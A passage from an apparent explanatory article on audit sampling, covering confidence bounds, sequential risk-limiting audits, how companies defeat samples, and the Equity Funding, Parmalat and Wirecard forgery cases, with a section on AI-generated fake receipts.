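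An unnecessarily high limit protects the auditor from accepting bad books, but it also makes the auditor reject good ones. The company then pays for more testing or comes under pressure to change figures that were acceptable. This happens most when the errors are small. Statisticians have looked for tighter limits since the 1970s.

Pap and van Zuijlen recommend an alternative called the "my dollar right or wrong" method. The auditor randomly counts each taint as either a whole error or no error, so the euro from invoice E would have a 25 percent chance of counting as false. The exact limits for whole errors then apply, and the method reaches its stated confidence at any sample size. In the example, the limit would be €1.5 million three times out of four, which passes, and about €2.37 million otherwise, which fails. The drawback is that the result can depend on a random number drawn after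 the evidence is collected, which an auditor might find hard to explain to a client whose books failed.

A newer method, which Gaffke proposed in 2005, needs no such lottery. Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that it keeps its stated confidence for every sample size if the observations are independent and bounded. Taints are bounded because they lie between 0 and 100 percent. The auditor calculates Gaffke's upper limit by adding one wholly false euro to the sample and averaging all the taints with random weights. The limit is the value that 95 percent of such averages would fall below.

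*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compared Gaffke's interval with eight others on small samples and found it the shortest of those that kept their stated confidence. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) also found it the shortest in simulations, but proved that it can still be improved slightly. Neither comparison used audit data. For the sample with one 25 percent taint, Gaffke's limit is €1.62 million and the Stringer bound, calculated exactly instead of with rounded factors, is €1.69 million, so the sample fails under both.

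### Items with too few euros

Monetary-unit sampling is meant to find overstatements and is weak at finding other errors. An auditor who would have a 20 percent chance of selecting a correctly recorded €100,000 invoice has only a 0.2 percent chance if the company recorded it at €1,000. So the larger the understatement, the less likely the auditor is to find it. Even when the auditor does find one, the upper limit is little help, because HighBond's software counts every understatement as zero when it calculates that limit. Derks lists four published adjustments for understatements.

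An item recorded at zero contains no euros, so it cannot be selected. A negative item, such as a credit note for returned goods, lowers the running total and may make the calculation wrong. Lakis and Masiulevičius advise removing both kinds from the list and testing them separately, which takes time. They also mention a proposal by Anderson and others to add a small constant to the zero items so that they can be selected.

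No such constant helps with an invoice the company never entered. Lakis and Masiulevičius therefore consider the method suitable for assets, which companies tend to overstate, but not for debts, where missing entries are the main danger.

### Checking one item at a time

An auditor who uses a fixed sample size has to guess the expected misstatement before seeing any evidence. If the guess is too low, adding items until the result looks acceptable would reduce the confidence level, as it does in tests of controls. *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (Hendriks, 2021) constructs tests for auditors that keep the same error rate no matter how often the auditor samples more items.

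Shekhar, Xu and colleagues developed the idea into a full procedure for financial audits in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023), with funding from the accounting firm PwC. The auditor draws an item without returning it to the pool, checks it, updates an interval for the misstated share of the total, and decides whether to draw another. In the basic version, each remaining item's chance of being drawn is proportional to its recorded amount, as in monetary-unit sampling.

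The interval comes from a series of imaginary bets. For each possible value m of the misstated share, the method starts with a stake of €1 and bets against m being the true value. After draw t the stake W(m) changes as follows:

new W(m) = old W(m) × (1 + λ × (Z − μ))

Here Z is the drawn item's misstated amount as a share of the whole book value, divided by the chance of drawing that item. If the first item drawn is invoice E, Z is its taint, 0.25. μ is the misstated share that should remain among the unchecked items if m is correct, and λ is the size of the bet, which must be set before the draw.

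If m is the true value, Z equals μ on average and the bets are fair. Someone who starts with €1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching €20. The method discards each value of m for which the bettor reaches €20, and the remaining values form a 95 percent interval. The 5 percent limit applies to the whole series of draws, so the auditor can look at the interval after every item without weakening the guarantee.

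The auditor stops when the interval is narrower than a width chosen in advance, for example 3 percent of the book value. An auditor who only wants to test the €50 million against the tolerable misstatement could instead stop once the upper end of the interval falls below €1.5 million. The interval also narrows because less of the total remains unchecked. After the auditor has checked items worth 90 percent of the total, the rest can add at most 10 percentage points to the misstated share.

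Shekhar and colleagues designed the procedure for auditors who have an AI system that scores every transaction for likely misstatement, but who don't know how accurate the scores are for this company and this year. They offer two ways to use the scores:

- If the scores are known to be close to the true misstated fractions, the auditor can draw items in proportion to amount times score. This sends the auditor to the suspicious transactions first. But if the system gives a badly misstated invoice a very low score, the auditor will seldom draw it, and when it does come up it has to count for a great deal. The interval must be wide enough to allow for such surprises.
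- If the accuracy is unknown, the auditor can keep drawing by amount and use the scores only to correct each result. When an item with an unusually high score comes up, the method subtracts part of the misstatement that the score predicted. It learns from earlier draws how much to subtract, and if the scores turn out to be unrelated to the errors, it learns to ignore them.

In both versions, poor scores make the audit longer but do not make its conclusion less reliable, because a person checks every drawn item. In the simulations, good scores reduced the number of items to check, but this reduction disappeared as the scores became less accurate. However, the simulated books were far less accurate than most real ones, and some misstated the large transactions by 40 to 50 percent.

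Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, ran the published code on real errors in four sets of labelled data. The records were labels on photographs and words instead of sums of money, and each label counted equally. The aim was to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5 percent confidence. Lin and colleagues also tested a method of their own, and these were the median numbers of labels that an expert had to check:

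| Data | Shekhar and colleagues, drawing by score | Shekhar and colleagues, correcting by score | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife records from Kenya | over 5,000 | 2,016 | 603 |
| CIFAR-10N (photographs) | over 5,000 | 2,404 | 790 |
| ReImageNet (photographs) | 1,671 | 2,631 | 1,394 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 1,575 | 233 | 281 |

Drawing records by score did badly on the first two sets, as Shekhar and colleagues warned it might when scores are unreliable. Correcting by score was safer there, but on CleanCoNLL a quarter of the runs had not reached the target after 5,000 checks, although the median was low.

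The newer method divides the records into groups, such as all the animals that one camera station labelled as zebras, and estimates the error rate in each group as the audit proceeds. It draws most often from large groups where the outcome is uncertain. It draws few records from a group in which almost every label is wrong, because the auditor already knows what to expect there. The method always makes some draws in proportion to group size, so every record can still be selected.

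Lin and colleagues extended the method to cases where some errors matter more than others. The Kenyan records are used to measure biodiversity, and landowners can receive payments based on such measurements. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species and can raise the payment, while confusing two common antelopes has little effect. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which the experts' corrections reduced to 4.94. For this score and four others of similar complexity, focusing checks on the labels that could change the result most required 36 to 71 percent fewer checks than choosing labels at random.

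## Drawing the sample so that the record-keeper cannot prepare for it

The calculations so far assume that the auditor sees each sampled record as it was before the draw. Suppose 10,000 of a company's 200,000 invoices lack approval. The auditor draws 60 at random, emails the list to the company and asks for the documents by Friday. About three of the 60 will be unapproved, so the company can pass by forging the missing signatures. If it had to prepare without knowing the sample, it would need to forge about 7,700 signatures to have even a 50 percent chance of passing.

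### List first, then the draw, then the documents

The auditor first obtains the complete list of invoices, with the number, date, supplier and amount of each, checks that the total agrees with the ledger, and keeps a copy that the company cannot change. If the company later removes an invoice or alters its amount, its list will no longer match the auditor's copy.

The auditor draws the random numbers only after fixing the list. If the company knew in advance that the auditor would pick positions 4,118 and 90,352, it could put sound invoices there. When software draws the numbers, anyone with the list and the software's starting number, called the seed, can reproduce the sample. The auditor should therefore choose a new seed after fixing the list and keep it secret until the documents have arrived. Recording the seed afterwards lets a reviewer repeat the draw.

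The documents should follow as quickly as possible, and ideally the auditor takes them from the files in person, because a delay gives the record-keeper time to alter them. This happened when the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, reviewed how the insurers Direct Line and Churchill handled complaints. According to The ExP Group's *Just forge the signature and it will be fine…*, the insurers first hired an accounting firm, which failed 28 percent of the 110 complaint files it reviewed. The insurers then altered 27 of 50 files before sending them to the regulator, and one employee forged staff signatures on seven internal documents. The regulator found this out by visiting the insurers' offices at short notice.

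### Four ways to choose the items

*Simple random sampling* gives every invoice the same chance of being chosen, so there is no pattern to exploit. However, the auditor needs a numbered list of the invoices, and a sample of 60 may include none from a small branch.

*Systematic sampling* takes every 3,333rd invoice after a random start. The PCAOB counts it as a random-based method, and it works well if the order of the list is unrelated to the errors. But a company that controls the order and can guess the interval, perhaps from last year's sample, can usually keep the errors out of the sample. If it puts its 10,000 unapproved invoices in the same 167 positions of every block of 3,333, there is a 95 percent chance that the sample will contain none of them and a 5 percent chance that it will contain nothing else. A simple random sample of the same size would have a 95 percent chance of including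 at least one.

If the company also knew the new interval, even ten random starts would raise the chance of detection only to about 40 percent. Shuffling the list before counting solves the problem. The auditor should also request all 60 invoices at once, because two consecutive requests reveal the interval and therefore the rest of the sample. The fixed intervals of monetary-unit sampling have the same weakness.

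*Stratified sampling* divides the list into groups, for example by amount, and draws separately from each. It can reduce the number of items needed, and it guarantees that every group is represented. But if the company knows the boundaries, it can move its false invoices into the group that the auditor samples most thinly. If the auditor examines every invoice above €10,000, for example, the company can split a false invoice for €40,000 into five for €8,000 each. The auditor can prevent this by setting the boundaries once the company can no longer change the list.

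In *haphazard sampling*, the auditor picks items without any system, for instance by pulling invoices from a drawer. The PCAOB accepts this for tests of amounts. However, the auditor can't calculate a confidence level from such a sample, and a company that has watched the same auditors for years may know which items they tend to pick.

### Equity Funding

The Equity Funding Corporation of America, based in Los Angeles, sold life insurance and mutual-fund shares as a package. A customer bought fund shares, pledged them as security for a loan and used the loan to pay the insurance premium. The company's fraud began as early as 1964, according to the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975). At first, staff recorded fictitious loans and commissions and made almost no attempt to create supporting documents.

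In 1969 the company's insurance subsidiary began recording bogus policies and selling them to other insurers. A buyer paid cash in the first year and expected to receive most of the premiums in later years. No customers were paying those premiums, so the subsidiary had to invent more policies to raise the money. At the end of 1972 it reported $3.2 billion of life insurance in force, of which about $2.1 billion was fictitious.

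The bogus policies sat among the real ones on the company's magnetic tapes. Flory and Cooper (1976) explain in *Equity Funding* that secret code numbers linked the bogus policies so that special programs could leave them out of selected printouts. Informants told the Securities and Exchange Commission that this business grew out of a scheme offering employees insurance with the first year free, its chairman told the Senate (Garrett, 1973). In 1972 the company used the computer to rebuild the subsidiary's books for the whole year, so that the false entries would not all appear in a single month. The AICPA committee noted that clerks could have done this by hand, but only with an enormous amount of work.

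The paper files were harder to produce. The company apparently made up documents only when auditors asked for them, and it could keep up with their requests. If an auditor selected a bogus policy, staff forged the policy, the application and the medical report, or handed over the papers of a real policy that had ended. *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (Robertson, 1973) describes a separate office where a few young women, who seem not to have understood its purpose, invented applications and health records. The company planned to give every bogus policy a file, but this work was far from finished when the fraud came out.

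To hide the false loans, the company tampered with the list the auditors sampled from. It had about 20,000 customers with loans and wanted to show 50,000. For the 1972 audit, it gave the auditors a printout that repeated real loans until the total was high enough, and left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Whichever line an auditor picked, the company could show a genuine loan file. If the auditors picked the same loan twice, staff produced either a forged file or the file of another loan with the same balance and last three digits.

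The auditors selected 2,000 loans to check with the borrowers. If the repetitions were spread evenly, a random sample of that size would have included about 60 pairs of lines for the same loan, and full loan numbers would have revealed them. But someone at the company ran the auditors' sample through the computer, found the duplicates and substituted the names and addresses of people who would send back the right answer.

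Even a simple comparison of totals could have exposed the loans. *How to audit a known fraud* (Grosman, 1976) describes the work of the court-appointed accountants after the collapse. They found that the ledger showed a balance of about $108 million, while the individual loans in the computer file added up to only $43 million. They also took control of the company's computer files and copied them, so that staff could no longer change the only version.

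A fired employee, not an audit, exposed the fraud. The company dismissed Ronald Secrist in February 1973, and in March he told New York's insurance regulator and a securities analyst what he knew. When the auditors then telephoned supposed policyholders, only six of the 35 they reached confirmed their policies.

The AICPA committee nevertheless concluded that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. For the loans, it said auditors should prepare the list under their own control, with names, full account numbers and balances, and reconcile it with the ledger. It recommended only minor changes to auditing practice, mainly that auditors should sometimes contact policyholders directly. When Flory and Cooper surveyed accounting firms in November 1973, only 3 percent of the 105 that replied had made formal changes to how they audited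 computer-based accounts.

The committee's conclusion is convincing for the loan list, where auditors could have found the duplicates and the gap in the totals. It is weaker for the policies. The committee was made up of accountants judging their own profession's standards, and it did not investigate what the auditors had actually done. A jury convicted three of the parent company's auditors of securities fraud, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Weiner* (1978), so their audits were a poor test of ordinary procedures. But another large firm, Haskins & Sells, audited the insurance subsidiary from 1968 to 1971 and also missed the bogus policies. The committee itself did not expect auditors to recognise skilful forgeries.

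### When a document cannot be produced

If a company has not had time to forge a record, the only sign may be a missing document. In early 1971 the accounting firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell checked a sample of Equity Funding's policies for one of the insurers that had bought them. According to Robertson, more than 20 percent of the sample had problems, including some missing files. The accountants then wrote to the salesmen and received confirmations for 49 of 66 letters. When the accountants returned later that year, officials said they were too busy to help, and the accountants left and did not come back.

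A missing invoice ordinarily counts as a deviation in a test of controls, so two missing invoices in a sample of 60 raise the upper limit for the deviation rate to 10.2 percent. An auditor who ignored them and reported 58 clean invoices would get a limit of 5.0 percent.

Replacing the missing invoices with new random ones is worse, because the company can then withhold every bad one. If 20 percent of its invoices were bad, it would withhold about 12 of the first 60, and more of the replacements, until the auditor had 60 good ones. The auditor would then report a clean sample, however bad the remaining invoices were.

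For tests of amounts, the PCAOB's standard lets the auditor leave a missing item unexamined if treating it as misstated would not change the conclusion. If it would, the auditor should consider other procedures that could provide enough evidence for a conclusion. In the earlier example, the auditor sampled 100 invoices from €50 million in receivables and could tolerate €1.5 million of misstatement. If one invoice is missing and the auditor treats its whole amount as misstated, the upper limit on misstatement rises to about €2.4 million. The auditor then needs other evidence that the customer owed the money, such as a later payment.

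The auditor also has to ask why the document is missing, and what its absence implies about the risk of fraud and the honesty of management. The same questions apply to a document that turns up a week late, because the company has had time to create it and it therefore shows little about what was in the file on the day of the draw.

### What AI-made receipts and invoices change

Equity Funding needed clerks, forms and time to invent a medical report. *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting* (Thornton, Aljuaid and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI models can produce realistic invoices and receipts within seconds and in large numbers. The models can also follow a supplier's usual numbering and write emails to go with a false invoice. The Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* warns that a language model can create a long paper trail for a nonexistent supplier.

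Thornton and colleagues, one of them from the accounting-software company Sage, built a partly automated system for altering documents. Software located the text in an image, a person chose what to change, and an AI model redrew that part. They made 5,324 altered images, 4,977 of invoices and 347 of receipts. Standard measures of image quality showed very little visible difference from the originals, but they do not measure how often an accountant would be fooled.

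Most figures on the actual use of AI-made receipts come from companies that sell software for checking expenses. One of them, AppZen, found none among the fake receipts it detected in March 2025. The share was about 14 percent in September 2025, according to *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that it was 70.8 percent by mid-May 2026. The 2026 figure covers 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, totaling $148,143, or about $100 each. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that before AI, people mostly faked receipts with templates from dubious websites.

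These percentages are shares of detected fakes, and AppZen's co-founder says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes are still an extremely small part of all receipts. The increase could also partly reflect better detection of AI-made images. Surveys suggest the practice is more widespread. Emburse, which also sells expense software, found that four in ten US employees said they had used AI to make a fake receipt (O'Bannon, 2026, *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense*). In Britain, 29 percent of employees admitted to generating or altering receipts with AI (Emburse, 2026, *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI to Generate*). Some respondents had only recreated a lost receipt.

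All of these figures concern employees who deceived their employers. They don't measure how often companies fabricate documents for their auditors, but the same tools would work for that.

Detection is improving as well. AppZen's sales page *AI-generated fake receipts* claims its specialised models catch forgeries that general-purpose chatbots miss. Thornton and colleagues adapted an existing detector that marks the altered part of an image, and reported promising results on standard sets of invoices and receipts. They also recommend checking a file's metadata, such as its recorded origin and editing history. But they expect forgers to adapt to each new detector, so an auditor cannot assume a document is genuine just because a tool has passed it.

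Speed alone no longer protects the sample if the company can forge a document while the auditor waits. When the records are electronic, the auditor can copy the entire archive before drawing the sample, as the court-appointed accountants at Equity Funding copied the computer files. The company then has to forge documents in advance, without knowing which ones the auditor will examine. Even that has become easier, because a model that takes ten seconds per invoice could produce 10,000 false ones in little more than a day.

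Electronic invoicing and digital signatures offer stronger protection, because the auditor can check who sent an invoice and whether anyone has changed it since. Europe is moving towards compulsory e-invoicing, but Thornton and colleagues note that many small businesses still use manual invoices, and that a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login can still enter false data.

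## How forged confirmations passed the audits of Parmalat and Wirecard

Equity Funding's fraud was spread over thousands of policies and loans, and staff had to forge a file for each one the auditors picked. The Italian dairy group Parmalat and the German payments company Wirecard needed far fewer forgeries because their books recorded the missing money as a few enormous balances with outside parties. An auditor usually tests such a balance by asking the outside party to confirm it, so a few false letters could make billions appear to exist.

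### Bonlat's account at Bank of America

In 2002 Parmalat reported revenues of €7.7 billion and had about 36,000 employees in thirty countries. But it was losing money in South America, and its founder, Calisto Tanzi, was diverting company funds to his family's tourism firms. Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures* uses managers' testimony and Italian press accounts to reconstruct how the company hid the losses and the diversions.

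Parmalat recorded sales of fictitious assets to Bonlat Financing Corporation, a subsidiary it had set up in the Cayman Islands in 1999, and counted what Bonlat owed for them as an asset. But debts between members of a group cancel out in the group's combined accounts, so Bonlat had to show assets from outside the group. Staff forged papers for sales to other companies, including one of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. Fausto Tonna, the finance chief, later admitted that this would have amounted to 60 gallons of milk for every Cuban. An auditor could have worked out, without asking Parmalat for any documents, that the order came to about 27 kilograms of powder for each of Cuba's 11 million people.

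The proceeds of these sales had to appear in a bank account. Tonna testified that he and his colleagues picked Bank of America at random and forged its documents with a scanner, a computer and a printer. Italian prosecutors confirmed the use of a scanner, according to The CFO's *Parmalat*. At the end of each quarter, the managers estimated how much debt Bonlat had built up, looked at the group's financial targets, and forged documents for the revenue they needed.

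By the end of 2002 Bonlat's books showed €3.95 billion in cash and securities at the bank in New York. The whole group claimed to have about €4.2 billion.

### The letter of 6 March 2003

The accounting firm Grant Thornton audited Bonlat and needed the bank to confirm the balance directly, without going through Parmalat.

American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* describes what was known in January 2004. Bonlat, a Parmalat subsidiary, told Grant Thornton that it had three accounts at Bank of America and authorised the firm to verify them. Grant Thornton reportedly prepared a request, but it was unclear whether the firm sent it or let Bonlat post it. Three months later a reply arrived on the bank's letterhead, dated 6 March 2003. It listed a demand deposit of $336 million and two securities deposits, of $849 million and $3.54 billion.

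The letter bore the signature of Agnes Belgrave, who worked in the bank's New York office, but she said she had never signed it. The bank said that it had never received the request and that the accounts had never existed.

If the subsidiary posted the request, its staff could have thrown it away and written the reply themselves, which would fit the bank's statement. But a request that Grant Thornton posted itself could also have failed to reach the bank, for instance if the client had supplied a false address. The Independent's *'Immense chasm of debts' at Parmalat travel firm* reports a more serious allegation, that Grant Thornton failed at least eight times to send confirmation requests when it audited Parmalat's subsidiaries.

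Grant Thornton certified Bonlat's 2002 accounts on the basis of this letter, according to *Cassazione Penale, sez. V, 20 luglio 2011, n. 28932* (2011), a judgment of Italy's highest court of appeal.

Deloitte had replaced Grant Thornton as the group's main auditor in 1999, because Italian law required a company to change auditors every nine years. Parmalat got round the rule by leaving most of its offshore companies with Grant Thornton. Deloitte then relied extensively on Grant Thornton's work when it certified the accounts of the whole group, including, for most of Parmalat's cash, Grant Thornton's reading of one letter.

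### How the balance came undone

Investors were the first to doubt Parmalat's cash, and they did so without seeing any of its records. In February 2003 the company announced a €500 million bond, and investors could not understand why a group that reported more than €3 billion in liquid funds wanted to borrow. Parmalat withdrew the bond the next day. Consob, the Italian securities regulator, began asking questions, and in September it demanded documents on the money Parmalat said it held at Bank of America.

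At the end of October Deloitte said it could not certify Parmalat's financial statements, because it lacked information about Epicurum, a Cayman Islands fund in which Bonlat had a stake. On 8 December Parmalat failed to repay a €150 million bond. The next day Tanzi's son told a New York investment firm that the cash was not there and that the company had only €500 million, according to a complaint by the American securities regulator, the SEC (2003).

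Under pressure from Consob, Grant Thornton asked Bank of America about the account again. The bank answered in a three-line fax that Bonlat had no account there and that the letter of 6 March was false. L'Unità (2003) reported that Parmalat learned this from Consob.

Sources give different dates for the denial. Parmalat's statement, which the American magazine CFO summarised at the time, dates both the new request and the bank's answer to 17 December 2003. The Corte di Cassazione gives 17 December in one passage and 19 December in another. Storelli dates the fax to 9 December and the request for it to 19 December, so at least one of those dates must be wrong. Most probably the bank replied on 17 December and Parmalat made the reply public on 19 December, the date of the press release that the SEC cites.

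Parmalat filed for bankruptcy protection on 24 December. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers soon put Parmalat's debt at €14.3 billion, nearly eight times the declared figure. The SEC (2004) amended its complaint to allege that the group had overstated its cash and securities at the end of 2002 by at least €2.4 billion. That minimum is below the €3.95 billion in Bonlat's books. Parmalat settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

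### Findings against Parmalat's auditors

In December 2008 a Milan court convicted Tanzi of market manipulation, obstructing Consob and an offence concerning false auditors' reports. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2010. The Milan court also fined Grant Thornton's former Italian firm, by then called Italaudit, €240,000 under a law that holds companies liable for certain offences.

Parmalat executives testified that the chairman of Grant Thornton's Italian firm and its lead partner on the audit knew the group's true condition and helped set up the schemes. One executive said the two had advised the company to create Bonlat. Police arrested both men on 31 December 2003, and both denied taking part in the fraud. Most of their accusers were under investigation themselves and had a reason to share the blame. Grant Thornton said Parmalat had duped it, and its international network expelled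 the Italian firm.

If the auditors believed the letter, it caused the audit to fail. If they knew the truth, it was meant to give them something to put in the file, and it deceived Deloitte, the regulator and the investors. A better forgery detector would have helped only if the auditors believed the letter.

American courts did not settle the question. In 2005 a New York judge let investors' fraud claims proceed against the international networks of Deloitte and Grant Thornton, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, but decided only that the investors had stated their claims adequately. In 2009 the same judge ruled for Grant Thornton and Bank of America in suits that Parmalat's administrator had brought because, as SEC Actions' *Claims Against Auditors and Bank Dismissed in Parmalat* explains, a party cannot recover damages for a wrong in which it took part.

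### Third-party acquiring at Wirecard

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for merchants, a business called *acquiring*. In *third-party acquiring*, it referred merchants to a partner company, which was supposed to process the payments. Wirecard counted the merchants' fees as revenue and the partner's commission as a cost, so the partner owed it the difference.

Wirecard booked most of this business through three partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. According to an internal spreadsheet reported by the Financial Times in 2019, the three contributed €290 million of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2016, or 95 percent of the group's total.

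Wirecard had agreed to cover any losses the partners suffered from reversed payments or fines by the card networks, and had to provide cash as security. According to Wirecard's books, the partners therefore paid most of what they owed Wirecard into *escrow accounts*, which a trustee held on its behalf. Wirecard could thus report revenue for years without the money ever reaching an account of its own.

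### What KPMG could trace

In October 2019, after a series of articles in the Financial Times, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation*, dated 27 April 2020, covers the third-party business from 2016 to 2018. KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenues from this business existed.

It had received plenty of documents, but almost all were electronic copies that it could not authenticate, and few came from anyone independent of the business under investigation:

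| What Wirecard's books showed | What KPMG had as evidence | Who had written it |
|---|---|---|
| About €1 billion paid into escrow accounts, 2016–2018 | Balance confirmations | The trustee |
| €85 million paid into ordinary accounts, 2016–2018 | Bank statements | Wirecard Bank, a subsidiary of Wirecard |
| The volume of payments processed, 2016–2018 | Quarterly statements, screenshots and minutes of meetings | The partners and Wirecard |

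KPMG could therefore trace only about 8 percent of the partners' payments to bank statements, and those came from Wirecard's own bank. For the rest, KPMG considered it absolutely necessary to have statements or a confirmation from the bank where the trustee supposedly kept the money, but it received neither. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019, and KPMG learned that it no longer answered enquiries.

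KPMG found no difference between the escrow balances in Wirecard's books and those the trustee had confirmed to the auditor. The match was not evidence that the money existed, because the bookkeepers had taken their figures from the trustee's confirmations. Each quarter they made a single entry to bring the balance up to the trustee's figure, so the books would have matched even if that figure had been €50 million higher.

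Checking the fee calculations had the same weakness. For about 75 percent of the partners' revenue, KPMG could at least partly check whether the fees followed the contracts, and it found only small deviations. But applying the correct rate to an invented payment volume also produces a fee that follows the contract.

Some Wirecard documents reached KPMG suspiciously late. Wirecard had told KPMG that its quarterly meetings with the partners had no formal minutes before 2018. On 23 April 2020, four days before the date of the report, KPMG received minutes for 2016 and 2017 from EY, the group's auditor. A day earlier, KPMG had received contracts with fee terms that were missing from the earlier copies. KPMG did not test the authenticity of anything delivered on or after 17 April.

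### Four new accounts

A second trustee, an Asian law firm, had taken over in late 2019 and supposedly moved the money to two other banks. KPMG received copies of statements for four accounts, two at each bank. Each account had opened in December 2019 with €1,000 and received one large transfer on 16 December. The statements were in the trustee's name, did not mention Wirecard, and did not show that the money had come from the partners.

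On 4 March 2020 KPMG's staff visited the banks, and a branch employee at one bank said the money was held for Wirecard. Later that month the banks apparently confirmed this in letters to EY, but KPMG saw only scans of them. For both accounts at one bank, the confirmed balance was €1,000 lower than the balance on the statement. KPMG was told that the bank had left out the opening deposit because it belonged to the trustee.

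KPMG did not accept the letters as proof. It wanted direct replies from the bank departments that normally handled such enquiries, not from a branch. Because of the coronavirus pandemic, it did not receive them before it reported.

### More than 200 million records

Wirecard had no transaction database of its own for 2016 and 2017, and the partners had not supplied theirs. But it moved the third-party business to its own platform during 2019. On 15 April 2020 it gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, covering 863 merchant accounts.

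KPMG added up the transactions for each partner and compared the totals with the partner's monthly statement. They differed by between zero and 0.017 percent. KPMG also examined how the payment amounts were distributed, looked for unusually large ones, and checked which data fields were filled in. Wirecard gave plausible answers to KPMG's questions. At that interim stage, nothing had given KPMG significant doubts about the authenticity of the data.

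All of these tests compared one set of figures from Wirecard or its partners with another, or looked for irregularities within a single set. They could expose a careless forgery. But if a forger had generated the transactions first and then added them up to write the monthly statements, the main comparison would have shown no difference.

KPMG had planned to bring in outside evidence by matching the December figures with payments into the trust accounts and by asking merchants to confirm transactions, some chosen deliberately and others at random. It had done neither by the time of the report, and it warned that its results might change.

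### The banks' answer in June 2020

EY was still auditing the 2019 accounts when Wirecard announced, on 18 June 2020, that EY had not found sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in the trust accounts, about a quarter of the group's balance sheet. Wirecard also said there were signs of false balance confirmations. The two banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were bogus. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system.

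On 22 June Wirecard said the €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. In 2022 a Munich civil court declared its accounts for 2017 and 2018 void.

The criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two others began in Munich in December 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing billions in revenue. One defendant, Oliver Bellenhaus, is also the chief prosecution witness and has confirmed the main points of the charges. Braun says that he is innocent and that the business was real. He says Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who fled in 2020, and others stole the proceeds without his knowledge.

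The judges' comments strongly suggest that they will reject this defence, but they have not yet ruled on it. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that extensive investigation had produced no evidence that the third-party business existed or that the theft Braun alleges took place. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that the court called Braun's theory speculation. Braun still maintained in November that Marsalek had deceived him, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that the court expects to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

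If the verdict follows Födisch's remarks, the records for December 2019 cannot document genuine business with the three partners, even if the figures added up. Bellenhaus's confession supports that conclusion, but at least some of the records could be real if Braun's account is true.

### EY's audits

EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years before refusing in 2020. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not asked OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held Wirecard's money, to confirm the balances in its audits for 2016 to 2018. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Singapore prosecutors charged the trustee's director in 2020 with falsifying letters about such balances.

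EY defended itself as another victim of the fraud. In a statement that June, it described "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" involving several parties around the world and argued that even extended audit procedures may not uncover a fraud in which outsiders collude with the company. It also pointed out that its work on the 2019 accounts had exposed the false confirmations.

This argument has some merit. The trustee was formally an outside party, and an auditor who obtains confirmation from an outside party has followed a recognised procedure. KPMG stressed that a forensic investigation sometimes requires stronger evidence than an ordinary audit, so its refusal to accept the trustee's confirmations does not by itself prove that EY should have refused them.

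The trustee said that the money was at a bank, and EY could have asked that bank. EY also had more reason than usual to be cautious. Wirecard had chosen the trustee, and KPMG received no evidence that anyone had assessed the trustee's finances or reliability. The sums were large, and by the time EY approved the 2018 accounts, the Financial Times had publicly questioned the three partners.

In 2023, Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks. It also fined five individual auditors. The decision concerned the quality of EY's work, and APAS did not find that the firm had knowingly taken part in the fraud.

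### Balances that any sample would have included

Neither fraud depended on which items the auditors sampled. A monetary-unit sample of only 60 from Parmalat's €4.2 billion would have had a sampling interval of €70 million. The smallest of Bonlat's three accounts was several times that size, so the sample would have included all three. Wirecard's €1.9 billion was supposedly in four accounts at the end of 2019, and an auditor would ordinarily examine every balance of that size rather than take a sample.

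The auditors examined these balances. Grant Thornton had a letter for Bonlat's accounts, and EY had the trustee's confirmations for the escrow accounts. Adding smaller items to the sample would not have helped them verify these balances, because reading those items does not make a forged letter easier to detect. The auditors lacked a reply from Bank of America itself in March 2003, and one from OCBC for each year from 2016 to 2018.

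## Why a larger sample does not expose forged records

A confidence level assumes that the auditor recognises every bad record in the sample. The auditor may miss forged records, so the sample-size formula needs another term, the *detection probability* s, which is the chance that an auditor who examines a bad record recognises it as bad.

Suppose that 5 percent of a company's invoices are false and the auditor recognises half of the false ones they see. A randomly drawn invoice exposes the problem only if it is false and the auditor notices, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent. If p is the share of bad records, the chance that n draws all fail to expose any is:

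(1 − p·s)^n

For 95 percent confidence this has to be at most 0.05, so n is at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p·s), or roughly 3/(p·s). If 5 percent of the invoices are false, the results are:

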